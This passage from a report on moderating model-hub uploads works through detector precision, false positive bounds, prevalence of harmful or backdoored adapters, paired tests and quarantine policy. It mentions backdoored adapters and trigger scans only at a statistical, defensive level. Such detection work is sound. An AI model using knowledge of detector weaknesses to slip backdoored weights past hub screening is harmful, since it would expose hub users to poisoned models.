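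High precision is possible even when malware is rare. The detector in *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 of them were malicious, a precision of 78 percent. Most of the false flags were test demos that used suspicious functions harmlessly. The reviewers checked only the flagged packages, so nobody knows how many the detector missed. They could also read the code, whereas a moderator cannot tell what a weight matrix does by reading it.

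### What a test without errors proves

Some weight detectors made no false positives at all in their published tests, but the tests were too small to show that the rate is as low as a hub needs. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of no errors on n randomly chosen benign adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

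p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. The table applies each limit to a collection of 63,288 harmless adapters, the number of adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed.

| Benign adapters tested without an error | Highest plausible false positive rate | False flags on 63,288 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 3,700 |
| 627 | 0.48% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6 |

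Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 benign adapters for each of their three model families. Pooling the families gives 150 adapters and a limit of 2 percent, but that limit applies only to the average of three separate detectors. Africa and colleagues tested an age detector on 627 adapters unrelated to age, and it gave no confident answers. They repeated the test with a detector for SDXL and again found no errors in 627. The true rates may be much lower than these limits, but the tests cannot show that.

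The formula also assumes that the test adapters are a random sample of what the hub will screen. The 50 benign adapters in each family came from only four datasets, which the researchers had also used for calibration. The 627 adapters included no adapters trained on ordinary pictures of children, which are the hardest harmless cases for an age detector.

Choosing a strict threshold also requires many benign adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues placed theirs a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned score in a validation set of about 100 adapters. A set that small gives almost no information about the one benign adapter in a thousand with the most unusual weights. A hub could choose a threshold much more reliably because it already has thousands of ordinary adapters to score. Some may be harmful without anyone knowing, but if harmful adapters are rare,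 they will distort the threshold only slightly.

### How common harmful uploads are

The available counts of harmful uploads differ by a factor of more than a thousand across kinds of harm. The last column gives the precision, at each prevalence, of a detector that catches 95 percent of harmful uploads and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

| What the count covers | Number | Prevalence | Precision |
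|---|---|---|---|
| Models openly tagged as uncensored or similar | About 6,500 of 3 million | 0.2% | 17% |
| Image adapters with a backdoor-like training record | 22 of 13,224 | 0.17% | 14% |
| Repositories with malware in a GGUF model | 5 of 3,273,389 | 0.00015% | 0.015% |

Uncensored models are fairly common because many people want them and free tools make them easy to produce. Someone who hides malware in a model needs a criminal purpose and risks losing the account. Düzgün also counted only malicious models that were still online, not those Hugging Face had already removed. Prevalence among new uploads, which is the relevant figure for a screen that runs at upload, could therefore be higher.

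Prevalence also depends on the definition of harm. Most of the leading image editors Stan describes would undress a woman on request, so most flags from a behavioural test for that ability would be correct.

None of these counts measures hidden harmful training. Tags and training records show only what uploaders left visible, and the malware scan did not test for behaviour in the weights.

A hub might hope to estimate the hidden prevalence from the number of flags. If a detector flags a share q of all uploads, then

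q = πT + (1 − π)F, so π = (q − F) / (T − F)

Suppose the detector flags 1.1 percent of uploads, with a true positive rate T of 95 percent and a false positive rate F of 1 percent. The estimated prevalence is 0.11 percent, or about one in 900. But if F is really 1.1 percent, the estimate is zero. The hub would have to know F to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which would require testing the detector on hundreds of thousands of benign adapters.

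A better way to estimate prevalence is to investigate a random sample of uploads thoroughly. If investigators found nothing harmful in 3,000 adapters, they could be 95 percent confident that the prevalence was below 0.1 percent. This would work for adapters that make a model comply with harmful requests, but even a thorough investigation can miss a hidden backdoor.

### Adding a second test

A hub can raise precision by running a second test on every flagged adapter and acting only if both tests flag it. Suppose the second test also has a false positive rate of 1 percent and detects 90 percent of harmful adapters. It would flag about 86 of the 95 harmful adapters and 10 of the 999 harmless ones among the 1,094 that the first test flagged in the original example. Precision would rise from 8.7 percent to about 90 percent, and the two tests together would still catch about 86 percent of all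 harmful adapters.

This result assumes that the tests make independent errors. In particular, the second test has to be as reliable on the 999 harmless adapters that the first test wrongly flagged as it is on harmless adapters in general. The table shows the results if it is less reliable on those 999.

| Share of the first test's false flags that the second test repeats | False flags left | Precision |
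|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 46% |
| 50% | 500 | 15% |
| 100% | 999 | 7.9% |

In the last row, the second test makes precision slightly worse, because it misses a few harmful adapters and clears none of the harmless ones that the first test flagged. Whether the two tests miss the same harmful adapters matters much less than whether they wrongly flag the same harmless ones. The first test misses 5 of the 100 harmful adapters and the second misses 10, so the pair always catches between 85 and 90.

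Different scanners can make the same mistakes. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports that two scanners for malicious code wrongly flagged the same 16 of 252 harmless model files, so requiring both to agree would not have removed any false flags. If their errors had been independent, they would have had about one false flag in common. Both scanners treat getattr, a common Python function, as dangerous, although harmless models often use it.

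Weight detectors could share errors for similar reasons. Two detectors trained on the same collection of adapters may both learn the same accidental difference between its harmful and benign examples. A weight detector and a scan that searches for triggers may both flag an adapter as backdoored because it has a harmless trigger word. Africa and colleagues call the signals from their weight-based detector and from Gaussian probing "partly independent" because combining them improved the results. But they measured how well the pair identified an adapter's subject, not how often both raised the same false alarm at a strict threshold.

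The best second test uses a different kind of evidence. If a trigger scan suggests a word and the model misbehaves when a moderator types it, the moderator has seen the harm directly. At the price of about $1 that Egler and colleagues gave for a basic audit, testing only the 1,094 flagged adapters would cost about $1,100, compared with $100,000 for testing every adapter. Flags for CSAM would still have to go to an authorised organisation.

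Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any of its file scanners gives, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). This catches more malware than requiring the scanners to agree, but it also flags more harmless files. If two independent tests each had a false positive rate of 1 percent, this rule would wrongly flag about 2 percent of harmless files, compared with 0.01 percent if both tests had to agree.

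Precision also improves if the hub screens a group with a higher share of harmful uploads. Montaruli and colleagues sorted the malicious packages their detector found into 22 campaigns, in which attackers typically uploaded nearly identical code within a few days. If one adapter from an account proves harmful, the account's other uploads are much more likely to be harmful too. In a group where a tenth of the adapters are harmful, the precision of the same detector would rise from 8.7 percent to 91 percent.

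### How many flags reviewers can check

Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed two PyPI maintainers and an academic researcher about malware scanning. Administrators were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute each, and removing about 20 malicious packages a week already took all of that time. PyPI received 20,000 releases a week, so a false positive rate of 0.01 percent would mean only two false alerts a week, but the administrators considered even that rate too high.

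PyPI tried automatic scanning in 2020 and turned it off two years later. In tests by Vu and colleagues, the scanner's rules flagged 59 percent of malicious packages and 15 percent of randomly chosen ordinary ones. With 20 malicious packages among 20,000 releases a week, those rates would produce about 12 correct flags and nearly 3,000 false ones, a precision of 0.4 percent.

At the 0.1 percent setting of Montaruli and colleagues' detector, checking all 173 flags from the 37 days would take about 33 minutes a week, which is over the 20-minute limit. Montaruli and colleagues argue that the detector would fit the limit, but they count only the false flags, which would take about 15 minutes a week to review. Reviewers would have to check every flag because they don't know in advance which ones are false.

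A smaller collection allows a much looser threshold. Montaruli and colleagues also ran the detector at the 10 percent setting on 1,596 packages used by a large software company. It raised 46 flags in 37 days, and its precision was zero because none of the packages was malicious. But a security engineer could check the flags in a few minutes a day, which is a reasonable amount of work for a good chance of catching a real attack. A company that downloads a few dozen adapters could use a weight detector in the same way, even if the detector raised too many false flags for a hub.

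PyPI now relies heavily on outside researchers, who scan packages and sort through the false positives before reporting. In 2025, it processed more than 2,000 malware reports and handled 92 percent of them within 24 hours (PyPI, 2025). Model hubs could also rely on outside researchers to find backdoors and unlabelled uncensored models, but not to find CSAM adapters.

### Matching the action to the precision

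Whether a hub should act on a flag depends on the precision of its flags and on how much harm a mistake would do. Let L be the harm prevented by acting against a harmful upload and C the harm done by acting against a harmless one. Acting does more good than harm on average if the precision is greater than C / (C + L). If leaving a harmful adapter online is 20 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, a delay is worthwhile at any precision above 4.8 percent. If a mistaken removal does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the precision has to exceed 50 percent. The values of L and C are judgements, but writing them down helps show why different actions need different thresholds.

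Ranking uploads for review requires the least precision, since a false flag wastes only a moderator's time. Moderators can start with the highest-scoring adapters and continue until they run out of time, so the hub doesn't need a threshold. Africa and colleagues suggest using their detector's confidence this way, alongside descriptions and other moderation checks.

Warning labels seem almost as mild, but they stop working if most of them are wrong. JFrog (2025), a security company, analysed the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" after scanning Pickle files and concluded that more than 96 percent were false positives. At least 28,000 other models were labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and JFrog thinks users ignored that label. The company had a reason to emphasise other scanners' mistakes because it was promoting its own, but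 the 16 errors over getattr are independent evidence of the same fault. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also acknowledges that code inside model weights is not always malicious. A more useful label would describe the finding, for instance that an adapter reacts unusually strongly to one word, without making any claim about intent.

A temporary hold is the most promising automatic action because the hub can reverse it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a status that prevents users from installing a project and its owner from changing it while administrators investigate. Previously, the administrators' main tool was deletion, which is very hard to undo. They quarantined about 140 projects in the first months and released only one, after its owner fixed a breach of the rules. People had reported these projects and administrators chose which to quarantine, so this is not evidence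 that automatic flags would be as reliable. PyPI was considering automatic quarantine if two trusted researchers, or one trusted researcher and one ordinary user, reported the same project. This two-stage test would be much weaker if both people had relied on the same scanner.

If a harmful upload is popular, many people may download it before a person acts. PyPI (2026) reports that users downloaded attackers' versions of LiteLLM, a widely used code library, more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before quarantine. A new adapter from an unknown account usually has a much smaller audience, so holding it for a day would inconvenience few people. With the detector in the original example, a hub would hold about 1 percent of harmless uploads. Vu and colleagues recommend an appeal process for any check that blocks publication.

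Removal needs stronger evidence. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. In disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Wrongful decisions are therefore common enough for appeals to matter, but these percentages aren't error rates for all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for a model hub.

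An uploader who appeals also needs a specific claim to respond to, such as that the model gave instructions for building a bomb. A score of 0.93 calculated from singular vectors is very hard to rebut. Before removing a model permanently, a hub should therefore confirm the harmful behaviour, match the file to a known harmful one or obtain a finding from an authorised tester.

Reporting an uploader to the police requires the strongest evidence, because a mistake could put an innocent person under criminal investigation. If the hub reported the uploader of every adapter flagged in the original example, it would report more than ten innocent people for each guilty one, assuming one adapter per person. Even with two independent tests, about one report in ten would be wrong. The hub can send a suspicious file to an authorised organisation for testing, and wait until that organisation has confirmed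 what the adapter does before accusing the uploader of a crime.
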